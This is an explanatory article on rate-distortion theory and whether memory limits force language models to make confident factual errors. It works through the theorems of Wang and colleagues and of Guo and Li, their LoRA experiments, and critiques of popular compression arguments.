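# Rate-distortion theory and whether language models must make factual errors

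## Compression, distortion and factual error: the basic ideas

Rate-distortion theory is the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, in which data is stored in fewer bits than an exact copy needs and is recovered with some error. For any tolerated level of error, the theory gives the smallest number of bits that will suffice. Claude Shannon laid its foundations in 1948 and proved the central theorem in 1959. Engineers have long applied it to sound, pictures and video, and researchers have more recently applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. What it learns is stored in a fixed number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters.

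Language models sometimes produce false statements that sound plausible and carry no sign of doubt. These are usually called hallucinations. One explanation is that the world contains more facts than a model's weights can store, so the model must get some of them wrong. This argument first spread as an analogy in magazines and the trade press, and theorems now make it precise. Whether it succeeds depends a good deal on what counts as information, error and memory.

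### Four quantities

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a quantity X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and this is the smallest average number of bits that an exact record of X requires. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, since there is nothing to record. A stranger's birthday, if all 365 days are equally likely, has an entropy of log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. When there are only two outcomes, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the usual symbol for the entropy is h(p).

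Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If X and Y are independent, knowing Y removes no uncertainty, so the mutual information is zero. If Y determines X completely, the mutual information equals the entropy of X.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

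KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The divergence is zero when the distributions agree, and it grows as P puts more probability on outcomes that are rare under Q. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, a proof about how language models memorize facts, Guo and Li (2026) interpret it as the extra bits per item needed to make outcomes follow P when by default they would follow Q. Suppose a system answers "true" to one claim in a thousand by default. Making it answer "true" every time on a chosen set of claims takes log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits per claim. If the system never answered "true" by default, the divergence would be infinite. The divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, because the order of the two distributions matters.

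The last of the four, the rate-distortion function, needs a measure of error. A distortion measure d(x, x̂) assigns a cost to getting back x̂ when the original was x. The simplest, Hamming distortion, charges 1 for a wrong symbol and 0 for a right one, so that the average distortion is the share of symbols that come back wrong. The rate is the number of bits stored per symbol. The rate-distortion function is then

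R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all ways of producing X̂ from X whose average distortion is at most D.

Rate-distortion theory minimises the mutual information between the original and its reconstruction. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) explains that anything the reconstruction reveals about the original must have passed through the store, so the mutual information measures the bits needed. The task is to find the reconstruction that needs the fewest bits while still being accurate enough. This minimum is R(D), where D is the allowed distortion. Codes that are accurate enough exist at any rate above R(D), but none exist below it.

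### Coin flips at half a bit each

Suppose the results of 100 fair coin flips must be stored in only 50 bits. The obvious scheme is to record the first 50 flips and guess the rest. The recorded flips have no errors and about half of the guesses are wrong, so about 25% of all the flips are wrong.

For a fair coin, the rate-distortion function is R(D) = 1 − h(D) for D up to one half. Setting this equal to half a bit gives D of about 0.11. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Evaluating R(D). Lossy Source-Channel separation* compare this error rate of 11%, the lowest possible at half a bit, with the simple scheme's 25%.

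The proof that nothing can beat 11% is short. Let Z mark the positions where the reconstruction is wrong. Flipping the marked positions in the reconstruction recovers the original exactly, so the uncertainty that the reconstruction leaves about the original is just the uncertainty about Z. If a share D of the positions is wrong, that uncertainty is at most h(D) bits per flip. The original had 1 bit per flip, so the reconstruction must account for at least 1 − h(D) bits per flip.

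To approach the limit, the encoder and decoder share a list of 2⁵⁰ strings, chosen in advance and spread out among the 2¹⁰⁰ possible ones. The encoder finds the string on the list closest to the actual flips and stores its position, which takes 50 bits. Each stored bit now helps a little in reconstructing all the flips, instead of recording a particular one.

The 11% figure is the limit for very long strings, and the error rate is higher for short ones. Krishnamachari shows that with two flips and one bit, the lowest error rate any code can achieve is 25%. One bit allows only two possible reconstructions, which can match at most two of the four possible strings, so each of the other two is reconstructed with at least one flip wrong. In theory, long enough strings could be stored with the same 25% error rate using only 0.19 bits per flip.

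Reducing the error rate by one percentage point also takes more bits when errors are already rare. Going from 11% to 10% takes about 0.03 more bits per flip, while going from 1% to zero takes about 0.08.

The choice of error measure matters a great deal when the items are facts rather than coin flips. With the simple scheme, anyone decoding the stored data can tell which 50 flips were recorded and which are guesses. With the best scheme, the errors are independent of the reconstruction, so nothing in the output shows which 11 flips are wrong. Hamming distortion does not reflect this difference, because it counts only wrong flips and does not allow for blanks. Someone who prefers 50 reliable answers and 50 blanks to 89 right answers and 11 undetectable errors needs a different measure, which will have its own rate-distortion function.

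An average over all items can also mislead. Only 1 in 365 possible claims about a stranger's birthday is true. An empty store that rejects every such claim is right more than 99% of the time, but it is useless because it also rejects the true ones. Guo and Li therefore limit errors on true claims and errors on false claims separately.

### A trained model as a compressed store

Training a language model is roughly like encoding, its weights are like the compressed data, and answering a question is like decoding. The analogy is not exact, because nobody designs the code and training aims to predict text, not to reproduce it. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue in *Learning is Forgetting* that training is best understood as lossy compression, in which a model keeps the information that helps with its objective and loses the rest. They followed an open model with 7 billion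 parameters through its training and found that its internal representations first gained information about the text to be predicted, then slowly lost information about the input that did not help with prediction. They measured activity inside the network as it processed text, mostly at the level of single tokens (words or pieces of words). Their results support the general view that training is selective forgetting, but they did not measure how many facts the weights store.

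For facts, the relevant quantity is the memory budget, which Guo and Li define as I(W;K), the mutual information between the weights W and a set of facts K. Informally, it measures how far the weights would narrow down the facts for someone who knew nothing else about K. The file size is only an upper limit on the memory budget. A model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes. Before training, when the weights are random, the file is just as large, but the memory budget is zero for any set of facts.

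Training raises the budget, though perhaps not by much. Guo and Li give two reasons to expect it to stay far below the number of parameters. Common training techniques discourage pure memorisation, and grammar, reasoning and other regularities take up part of the weights' capacity. To support the first reason, they cite work in which researchers heavily compressed a network's weights and used the result to prove guarantees about its performance on new data. If the compressed network does as well on the training data, the discarded bits stored little of that data. This argument comes from theories of why networks generalise, and a direct measurement for a particular set of facts would be stronger evidence.

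The budget matters because processing cannot create information. Answers that a model computes from its weights alone can contain no more information about K than the weights do, whatever the prompt and however long the computation. A proof can therefore ignore the architecture and use only the number of bits. This generality is a weakness in practice because the proof cannot provide that number, which has to be estimated for a real model. The limit does not apply to a model that looks facts up in a database, since those facts are stored outside the weights.

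### Random facts and patterned facts

The number of bits needed to store a fact depends on what else is stored with it. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the writer Ted Chiang (2023) imagines a file containing a million worked examples of arithmetic. An ordinary compression program would shrink the file somewhat, but the best compression would come from working out the rules of arithmetic and storing a calculator program instead. That program could reproduce every example in the file, and work out any other sum, without error.

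No rule can shorten a file of a million strangers' birthdays. Each birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so the file needs about 8.5 million bits, or roughly a megabyte. Such facts are random in the sense that nobody can infer them from other facts. Phone numbers and many biographical details are also of this kind. Kalai and Vempala use a similar idea in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, where they call facts "arbitrary" if their truth cannot be determined from the training data.

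Entropy makes the distinction between patterned and random facts a matter of degree. A fact is fully patterned if knowing all the other facts reduces its entropy to zero, and fully random if knowing them doesn't reduce its entropy at all. Many facts lie in between. A first name gives some information about a person's decade of birth, and the opening digits of a book's ISBN identify its publisher, while the later digits have to be learned separately for each book. Random facts are not always rare. The date of a famous battle is about as arbitrary as a stranger's birthday, but it appears in thousands of documents, so a model has many more chances to memorize it during training.

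Errors on facts that follow a pattern need a different explanation from errors on random facts. Chiang reported that GPT-3 correctly answered only about 10% of additions and subtractions with five-digit numbers, apparently because it failed to carry the 1. A model that gets such sums wrong has failed to learn the rule for carrying, which takes up almost no space, so a lack of memory is unlikely to be the cause.

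### Forgotten facts, wrong answers and fabrications

From here on, "hallucination" and "fabrication" both mean a plausible false statement given with confidence. Popular accounts tend to confuse hallucination with two other things.

Suppose a stranger's birthday, 3 March, appeared once in a model's training text, and a user asks the model for it. If the weights hold no usable trace of the date, the fact is forgotten, but that doesn't determine the reply. The model could reply "I don't know", which is incomplete but not false. It could reply "possibly in May, but I am not sure", which gives the wrong month but warns the user not to rely on it. Of the possible replies considered here, only "12 May", stated in the same tone as the boiling point of water, would be a hallucination.

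A model that has forgotten a fact does not have to make up an answer. In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Santosh Vempala observes that a model that said "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate. Such a model would also be worthless, so the serious question is how much a model must give up to avoid false answers. A wrong answer also need not involve forgetting, because the training text may itself contain the error.

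Guo and Li raise the same difficulty with earlier explanations based on compression. They write that compression explains why errors occur but not what form they take. With limited capacity, they argue, one would naturally expect forgetting, and it is less obvious why confident falsehoods are so common.

### The popular argument and its missing steps

Chiang published his essay in *The New Yorker* in February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. It opens with a photocopier error. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan on which three rooms were labelled 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three were labelled 14.13. To save space, the photocopier stored a single image for patches that looked alike, and it used one label for all three rooms. Blurred labels would have alerted readers to the error, but the copied labels were perfectly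 legible.

Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, after the common format for compressed photographs, and described its hallucinations as compression artefacts like the photocopier's. He wrote that if an algorithm has to rebuild text after discarding 99% of the original, we should expect much of the result to be invented. The 99% figure comes from a thought experiment about a private server with too little space, not from a measurement of any model. He was unsure whether one could get rid of the fabrication while keeping the harmless blur, the restating of text in other words.

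Amr Awadallah, co-founder of Vectara, which sells tools for reducing hallucinations, has made the case more strongly. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* (April 2024), he said that models train on orders of magnitude more data than they can store, and that where they cannot recall it exactly "they make up stuff and fill in the blanks". Datanami, a trade publication, reported his view that the problem is unavoidable because of the limits on compression that Shannon found. BigDATAwire's *Can We Learn to Live with AI Hallucinations?* (2025) reports his claim that text compressed beyond 12.5% enters a "lossy compression zone", where perfect recall is no longer possible.

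No fixed percentage can be the limit on exact compression, because Shannon's limit is the entropy of the source, which differs from one text to another. The arithmetic file can be compressed losslessly to a tiny fraction of its length, while a file of coin flips can't be compressed at all. The 12.5% figure may come from a rule of thumb for English prose of one bit per eight-bit character. Even prose can sometimes be compressed further. Chiang's essay mentions a prize for losslessly compressing one gigabyte of Wikipedia, and the winning entry at the time had reduced it to 115 megabytes, or 11.5%.

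The premise that models cannot hold all their training text is nevertheless sound. infoDOCKET's *AI Hallucinations Can't Be Stopped* (2025) quotes a report that puts the training data at tens of trillions of words and the models at billions of parameters. Ten trillion words of English take up about 60 terabytes, while 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 200 gigabytes, or a third of 1% of that. No known method compresses ordinary prose that far without loss, so the model must lose most of the exact wording.

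But a text can be compressed heavily without losing a particular fact. A biography of 2,000 characters takes up 16,000 bits as plain text, and the birthday in it takes 8.5. A system that stored only the birthday would compress the page to about 0.05% of its length and still answer the question about the birthday correctly every time. Web text also repeats the same facts, which adds to its length but hardly at all to its entropy. Awadallah's remark, in the same report, that models can reconstruct "almost 98%" of their training material is hard to assess because it comes with no distortion measure. The 98% could refer to the words, the meaning or the facts, and these would be very different achievements.

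The ratio of text size to model size is therefore not enough to show that a language model must make factual errors. It does not measure the entropy of the facts in question or how much memory the weights devote to them. Even when that memory is clearly too small, the ratio does not show whether the model will give no answer, a hedged guess or a confident falsehood.

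## The view that limited memory forces wrong answers

A sounder version of the argument from limited memory counts facts instead of words, treats them as random, and calculates how many a model with a fixed memory can get right. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) proved a theorem of this kind for closed-book question answering, in which a model answers from its weights alone. (Rongfeng Guo is not the Guo of Guo and Li.)

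### Random questions and a fixed memory

There are N possible questions, all with the same K possible answers. The true answer to each question is chosen independently and uniformly at random. The model receives the true answers to M randomly chosen questions and stores what it can in B bits of memory. It then receives one of the N questions at random and must give one of the K answers. The theorem sets a minimum for the probability that this answer is wrong.

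Real knowledge has patterns that help a model answer questions it has never seen. Wang and colleagues deliberately leave these patterns out. Without them, a model can do better than chance only on what it has stored, so a shortage of memory directly causes errors. Strangers' birthdays nearly meet this condition, with K equal to 365.

The set-up otherwise favours the model. The model can store the facts in any code and compute for as long as it likes before answering. It is also given the list of the M questions it saw and doesn't have to store it, so it can use all B bits for the answers. Wang and colleagues call this free addressing.

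### From bits to errors

Let X stand for the M true answers the model saw, W for the contents of its memory, and X̂ for the answers it later gives to the same M questions. The proof puts an upper limit on how much information X̂ can contain about X, then uses that limit to derive the minimum number of errors.

A memory of B bits has at most 2ᴮ possible states, so its entropy is at most B bits. The mutual information between two quantities never exceeds the entropy of either one. Therefore

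I(X; W) ≤ B.

The model works out its answers from the question, the memory and perhaps some random numbers. Of these, only the memory carries any information about X, and processing cannot add to it:

I(X; X̂) ≤ I(X; W) ≤ B.

Information theorists call this step the data-processing inequality.

The next step is to find how much mutual information a given error rate requires. The argument for coin flips carries over with one addition. Suppose that the model's answer to a single question is wrong with probability D. Not knowing whether it is wrong leaves at most h(D) bits of uncertainty about the truth, as before. But when it is wrong, the truth could now be any of the other K − 1 answers, which adds at most log₂(K − 1) bits in a share D of cases. The answer must account for the rest of the original log₂ K bits, so the rate-distortion function is

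R(D) = log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1)

for error rates between 0 and 1 − 1/K, the error rate of pure guessing. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Elements of Information Theory*, set this formula as an exercise. With K = 2 the last term disappears and leaves 1 − h(D), the function for coin flips.

Cover and Thomas also prove the general result that extends this from one fact to many. Because the facts are independent, the mutual information for the whole set is at least the sum of the amounts for the single facts. The function R(D) is also convex: as with coin flips, each further reduction in error costs more than the last. Uneven error rates therefore need at least as many bits as an even rate with the same average. If D now stands for the average error rate on the M facts, it follows that

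M · R(D) ≤ B, or R(D) ≤ B/M.

Let δ(r) denote the lowest error rate possible at r bits per fact, which is the inverse of the rate-distortion function. The error rate on the seen facts is then at least δ(B/M).

Questions that the model never saw are simpler. Their true answers have no connection with anything in memory, so any answer is right with probability 1/K and wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. A random question is one that the model saw with probability M/N. Weighting the two cases gives the theorem:

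error rate ≥ (M/N) · δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K)

The first term is the error from lossy recall, which is zero once the model has log₂ K bits of memory for every seen fact. The second is the error from guessing on unseen questions, which more memory does not reduce. Suppose there are 5,000 questions with ten possible answers each, and the model has seen 1,000 of them. Increasing memory from 640 to 2,560 bits lowers the minimum error on the seen facts from 53.1% to 9.6%. The minimum total error falls only from 82.6% to 73.9%, because guessing on the other 4,000 questions contributes 72 percentage points in both cases.

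Wang and colleagues show that the bound is tight. With the rate fixed, good codes get arbitrarily close to it as the number of facts grows. With few facts, even the best code does somewhat worse. The bound holds for any number of facts, so relying on asymptotic theory does not weaken the conclusion that errors are unavoidable.

### What 160 bits can do

The main worked example keeps the 5,000 questions and ten answers and limits memory to 160 bits. Each answer takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the memory can store 48 answers without error. Wang and colleagues calculated the following values from the formula, without using a language model.

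| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Minimum error on seen facts | Minimum total error | Total error when the model stores 48 facts exactly and guesses the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 0.011 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| 500 | 0.32 | 0.653 | 0.875 | 0.891 |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.891 |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 0.831 | 0.831 | 0.891 |

Storing 50 facts exactly takes 166 bits, 6 more than the memory holds, so the unavoidable error on them is about 1%. With 2,000 facts, the unavoidable error is 79%, not far below the 90% from pure guessing, even if the model saw every answer in training.

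Total error nevertheless falls as the model is trained on more facts. Each new fact somewhat lowers the error rate on one question from 90%. It also leaves fewer bits for the other facts, but with an ideal code their total loss in accuracy is smaller than the new fact's gain, because R(D) is convex. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 100% takes 3.32 bits per fact, while raising it from 10% to about 17% takes 0.032 bits. Using bits for small improvements to many facts therefore produces about eight times as many extra right answers as using the same number of bits to make a few facts certain.

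Even 0.032 bits per answer can improve accuracy if all the answers are encoded together, as with the shared list of strings for coin flips. In a list of 2¹⁶⁰ answer sheets, each with 5,000 random digits, a typical sheet is right on about 500 questions and the best sheet is right on about 845. Storing the best sheet's position on the list takes 160 bits. A model that uses the same 160 bits to store 48 answers exactly, and guesses the rest, gets about 543 right.

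As with the coin flips, the code with fewer errors doesn't show which answers are right. The 48 exact answers are completely reliable, while each answer on the sheet has only about a 17% chance of being right. The theorem doesn't answer Guo and Li's question of why errors sound confident, since a model using the sheet could accurately assign 17% confidence to every answer.

### Selective and forced storage

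Wang and colleagues distinguish selective memory, in which a model can store some facts and leave out others, from forced compression, in which it must fit all its data into the same memory. More data cannot hurt an ideal model with selective memory, because it can always leave out the additional facts. Under forced compression, each new fact lowers the number of bits per fact, so recall of the older facts gets worse.

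In the ideal case, however, a model that is free to store only some facts has the same total error as one forced to compress them all. Because R(D) is convex, the selective model does best by spreading its bits over all the facts, which is what forced compression does. The exact-storage column in the table shows a worse policy, in which the model may not store anything approximately.

The choice matters when some questions come up more often than others. Suppose users ask about only 50 of the facts. A model that spends all 160 bits on those 50 can get its error rate close to 1%. If it must divide the bits equally among all 2,000 facts, including the 1,950 that nobody asks about, its error rate is at least 79%. The choice also matters if a wrong answer is worse than no answer, or if training cannot find a code that spreads bits so efficiently. These conditions seem closer to a language model's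 real situation than uniform questions and perfect codes.

Patterns among the facts also affect the minimum error. Wang and colleagues consider base facts that each settle the answers to ten questions through known rules, as a date of birth settles a person's age in any given year. The model needs to store only the base fact. With 160 bits and 250 base facts, the minimum error on the 2,500 questions they cover is 53.1%, and the minimum total error is 71.6%, compared with 88.2% for 250 unrelated facts. The memory limit is the same in both cases, but each bit stored about a base fact helps answer ten questions. The calculation leaves out the memory needed to store the rules. An error in a base fact also spreads to all ten answers that depend on it.

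### Teaching random digits to language models

To see whether language models show the same pattern, Wang and colleagues invented entities with random names and gave each a random digit from 0 to 9. They trained models on 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 28,672 of these pairs, each written in two sentence templates. They then asked the models for the digits directly, in a paraphrase, and with the relation expressed differently. They also asked about entities absent from training, for which the expected error is 90%.

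The main tests used Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with about 8 billion weights. Nobody can set the number of bits that such a model devotes to a set of facts, so the experimenters varied the size of an adapter, a small set of new weights that training adjusts while the original model stays frozen. Their method, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. The width of the thin matrices is the adapter's rank. A rank-r adapter for a matrix with d inputs and e outputs has r(d + e) trainable weights (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize*), so a rank-64 adapter has 16 times as many as a rank-4 adapter on the same matrices.

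The error rates for direct questions about facts in the training data, averaged over three runs, were as follows.

| Facts in training | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.052 | 0.032 | 0.021 |
| 2,048 | 0.118 | 0.047 | 0.030 |
| 8,192 | 0.704 | 0.382 | 0.105 |
| 28,672 | 0.884 | 0.862 | 0.712 |

Errors rise with the number of facts, and larger adapters delay the rise. The differences are far greater than the variation between runs (the largest standard error in the table is 0.026). Three other models gave similar results at rank 16. The error rate of Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many weights, rose from 2.4% on 512 facts to 81.8% on 28,672. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only part of its weights for each token, it rose from 4.1% to 85.5%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, it rose from 3.5% to 84.6%.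 On entities that were not in training, this last model's error rate stayed within about one percentage point of the expected 90%.

Rephrasing the question raised the error rate. With 512 facts, the DeepSeek model was wrong on 3.5% of direct questions, 15.2% of paraphrases and 19.4% of questions that worded the relation differently. With 8,192 facts, the figures were 33.4%, 57.1% and 62.6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model must store a fact with enough fidelity to answer reworded questions. Lack of memory is a doubtful explanation of the gap, though. If the model can give the digit in reply to the direct question, its weights hold the digit, and it fails on the paraphrase because it does not retrieve it. The theorem does not cover such failures, because it assumes only one question per fact.

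A further experiment compared unrelated facts with facts that share a base, again with ten questions to each base fact. On 8,192 questions, the error rate was 44.7% when every answer was independent and 9.1% when the answers followed from 820 base facts. On 28,672 questions, the rates were 86.6% and 56.3%. Structure reduced errors, as the theory predicts, but at the largest size it helped less than the theory would allow. The 28,672 structured questions rest on only 2,868 base facts, but the model had a higher error rate on them than on 8,192 unrelated facts. One plausible reason is that learning and applying the rules also takes up training and memory.

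### Memory or training

According to the theorem, errors rise because a fixed number of bits is spread over more facts. The results for Qwen3-8B do not quite fit this explanation. With 2,048 facts, the rank-4 adapter gave about 1,600 more right answers than expected by chance. This surplus was about the same with 8,192 facts, but fell to about 460 with 28,672. With fixed memory, an ideal learner's surplus cannot shrink as it sees more facts.

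The rate-distortion function leads to the same conclusion in bits. To reach an error rate of 11.8% on 2,048 facts, the adapter had to hold at least 5,000 bits about them. An ideal 5,000-bit code would keep the error rate on 28,672 facts, the largest set, to about 73%. The measured rate was 88.4%, for which about 60 bits would be enough. So the adapter used far less memory on the largest set than it had on 2,048 facts.

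Estimates of adapter capacity also suggest that something besides memory was the obstacle. The 28,672 digits take about 95,000 bits. The rank-4 adapter has roughly 3 million trainable weights, based on the layer and head counts in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Wang and colleagues attached their adapters only to attention layers, the parts of a network that combine information from different positions in the text. Tan and colleagues found that adapters in these layers store less than adapters in other layers, and their best result for attention layers was 0.53 bits per weight on a smaller Qwen model. Even at that rate, the rank-4 adapter could hold about 1.6 million bits, or 17 times what the digits need.

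Reaching that capacity takes long training. Tan and colleagues went through their data hundreds of times, whereas Qwen3-8B was trained on each digit 20 times. The outcome was also very sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. When Tan and colleagues tripled it, the same kind of adapter stored nothing measurable. Their figure comes from single runs on a different model, so the factor of 17 is only a rough estimate, but it is large enough to make incomplete training a serious alternative explanation.

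Other researchers have found the same basic pattern. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught fictional phone numbers to Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For a given rank, recall fell as the phone book grew, and at higher ranks the phone book could grow larger before recall fell. Their experiment has a similar ambiguity, because they trained for 1,500 steps whatever the size of the phone book, so the model saw each number fewer times when there were more of them.

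Another of their tests kept the total number of trainable weights the same but changed how training used them. They compared one rank-32 adapter with eight rank-4 adapters on a phone book of 64,000 tokens. The single adapter could not hold the whole book, but the eight small ones, each trained on one part of it, kept high accuracy. The experimenters always switched on the right adapter for the question, which gave the small ones some extra information. Even so, the same number of weights held far more when training did not have to fit all the facts into one adapter. Interference between facts during training could produce this result even if the single adapter had enough bits to store the book.

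Wang and colleagues are cautious about what their experiments show. They describe rank as a stand-in for memory and warn against equating it with B, since the choice of layers, the training method and the architecture also affect how much an adapter can hold. They do not claim that language models use anything like the ideal code. Their facts are synthetic, and they list several causes of error that the design leaves out, including outdated knowledge, conflicting evidence, poor calibration and pressure to follow instructions. They do claim that errors on seen facts and errors on unseen facts are separate and that an experimenter can measure each. The data support this claim well, but give weaker support to the idea that a limit on bits causes the errors on seen facts.

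### Two assumptions behind the conclusion

The theorem does not depend on these experiments, but its conclusion requires two assumptions about the task. One is that the model must answer. "I don't know" is not among the K answers, and the experiments also counted any reply without a digit as wrong. A model allowed to decline could lose just as much information and give fewer false answers.

The other assumption is that the model can identify which facts it has stored without using any extra memory. If so, the model with 160 bits could give its 48 exact answers, decline the other 4,952 questions and never say anything false. In practice, identifying the stored facts takes memory too. A list of which 50 questions out of 5,000 the model had seen would take about 400 bits, more than twice the memory it has for the answers.

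## The view that confident false answers are the cheapest errors

Guo and Li's proof, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, concerns a model with limited memory whose only task is to identify the stored facts by telling true claims from false ones. They use it to offer a possible explanation of why such a model would confidently accept false claims instead of simply forgetting.

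Guo and Li's set-up removes two other causes of error, mistakes in the training data and facts missing from it. They assume a closed world, in which the training data contain every true fact and every other claim counts as false. A model with enough memory could therefore avoid all errors by accepting every claim in its training data and rejecting all others.

### Membership testing and the Bloom filter

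Computer scientists call this task membership testing, which means deciding from a compact memory whether an item belongs to a stored set. The best-known tool for it is the Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom devised in 1970. It consists of a row of bits, all 0 at the start, and a few hash functions, which are fixed rules that each turn any item into a seemingly random position in the row. To store an item, the filter sets the bits at its positions to 1. To check an item, the filter looks up the bits at that item's positions and accepts the item if those bits are all 1.

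Suppose a filter with 12 bits and two hash functions has to store three birthdays.

| Claim | Positions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, 3 March | 2 and 7 | Stored |
| Ben, 12 May | 4 and 9 | Stored |
| Cleo, 30 June | 7 and 11 | Stored |
| Ben, 3 March | 2 and 5 | Rejected, because bit 5 is still 0 |
| Ada, 12 May | 4 and 11 | Accepted, although it is false |

The last claim passes because Ben's birthday set bit 4 and Cleo's set bit 11. Five of the 12 bits are now 1, so a false claim with random positions passes with probability (5/12)², or about 17%. A stored claim always passes because the filter never resets a bit to 0, so all of the filter's errors are false positives. Nobody could recover the names and dates from the 12 bits, which only let someone check a given claim.

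Engineers tolerate these errors because the filter is small and a second check can catch them. Google's Chrome browser once used a Bloom filter to compare web addresses with a list of malicious ones, and ran a full check only on the addresses the filter flagged. When a language model answers from its weights alone, there is no full list to check the answer against.

A Bloom filter with a 1% false-positive rate uses about 9.6 bits per item, however long the items are. The best possible filter uses log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. In 1978, Larry Carter and colleagues proved that a filter that never rejects a stored item must use at least log₂(1/ε) bits per item for a false-positive rate of ε, when stored items are rare among possible ones.

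Guo and Li describe a scheme that reaches the limit but would be too slow for practical use. Its simplest case illustrates the formula. A hash function turns each claim into a random string of 0s and 1s. The memory holds one string of the same length, chosen so that it and each stored fact's string both have a 1 in an even number of positions. Each fact imposes one condition, and a memory string slightly longer than the number of facts can satisfy them all, so the memory needs about one bit per fact. A false claim satisfies the condition half the time by chance. Ten such memory strings, each with its own hash function, use about ten bits per fact, and one false claim in 1,024 passes all ten checks.

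### The memory needed to separate facts from non-facts

The theorem covers models that give each claim a score between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. There are u plausible claims, and n of them, picked at random, are facts. Let μ_K stand for the distribution of the model's scores on facts and μ_N for the distribution of its scores on non-facts. Each group has its own error measure and its own limit on the average error. The theorem deals with the sparse case, in which n grows without bound while the ratio n/u shrinks to zero. The memory budget per fact must then be at least

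I(W;K)/n ≥ min KL(μ_K‖μ_N)

where the minimum covers every pair of score distributions that keeps both average errors within their limits. Guo and Li also prove that suitable codes get as close to this minimum as desired.

Because non-facts vastly outnumber facts, the scores of non-facts serve as the baseline for the divergence. For example, in a filter that never rejects a stored item, facts always score 1 and non-facts score 1 with probability ε, so the divergence is log₂(1/ε), which is Carter's limit.

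A further theorem covers the kind of error as well as the amount. If only one pair of distributions reaches the minimum, the score distributions of any model whose memory use approaches the minimum must approach that pair. So if that pair includes confident falsehoods, a model that uses its memory as well as possible cannot avoid them by making a different kind of error.

### From a finite set of claims to the sparse limit

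Like the proof for random questions, this one starts from the fact that processing cannot add information. Each claim is labeled 1 if it is a fact and 0 if it is not. The model computes its scores from its memory, so the full set of scores cannot contain more information about the full set of labels than the memory does.

The next step reduces this to a single claim. Write p for n/u, the share of claims that are true. Choosing n facts at random from u claims produces an entropy of at least u·h(p) − ½ log₂(8n) bits. The uncertainty that the scores leave about all the labels together is at most the sum of what each score leaves about its own label. Let x be the label of one claim picked at random, and x̂ its score. Subtracting and dividing by n gives

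I(W;K)/n ≥ I(x; x̂)/p − log₂(8n)/(2n)

This holds for any finite number of facts and claims. The last term shrinks towards zero as the number of facts grows. With 15,145 facts, it is less than a thousandth of a bit.

What remains is to see what happens to the first term as facts become rare. Let μ̄ be the distribution of scores over all claims, true and false together. Then

I(x; x̂)/p = KL(μ_K‖μ̄) + ((1 − p)/p) · KL(μ_N‖μ̄)

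When almost every claim is false, μ̄ is almost the same as μ_N, so the first part approaches KL(μ_K‖μ_N). In the second part, the divergence shrinks as p² while the factor in front grows only as 1/p, so their product approaches zero.

Guo and Li show that the minimum is attainable by using a shared list, as in the coin-flip example. Each entry on their list is a complete sheet of scores, one for every claim. A long enough list contains an acceptable sheet for every possible set of facts, so the memory only has to store the position of an acceptable sheet for the actual facts.

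The sparse limit is useful even when facts are not extremely rare. Suppose one claim in 365 is true, as with guesses at a person's birthday, and a filter accepts every fact and one false claim in 32. The sparse limit predicts that the filter requires 5 bits per fact, and Guo and Li's first-order correction lowers this by only about 0.06 bits.

### One score for every fact and for some falsehoods

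The optimal pair of distributions depends on the error measure. Guo and Li first use log-loss, the usual measure of error for predicted probabilities. A score of x gives a loss of −ln x if the claim is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false. For a true claim, the loss is about 0.11 at a score of 0.9, about 4.6 at 0.01, and infinite at exactly 0.

Let ε_K be the limit on the average loss for facts and ε_N the limit for non-facts. If the limits are loose enough, a single score for all claims satisfies both and the model needs no memory. Otherwise there is exactly one optimum. Every fact gets the score

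x* = e^(−ε_K)

A share q of the non-facts gets this same score, where

q = ε_N / (−ln(1 − x*))

and all the other non-facts get 0. The cost is log₂(1/q) bits per fact. Guo and Li call the shared high score a "hallucination channel".

The proof shows why facts receive the same score as some falsehoods. Given any distribution of scores on non-facts, the distribution on facts that minimizes the KL divergence is the same one with the probability of each score x reweighted by x^λ. The error limits determine λ, which is greater than 1. Facts can therefore receive only scores that some non-facts also receive. A score that only facts received would identify them with certainty, which would make the KL divergence infinite. Because x^λ is zero when x is zero, no fact gets a score of 0. The last step shows that non-facts can receive only two scores, 0 and x*, so every fact receives x*.

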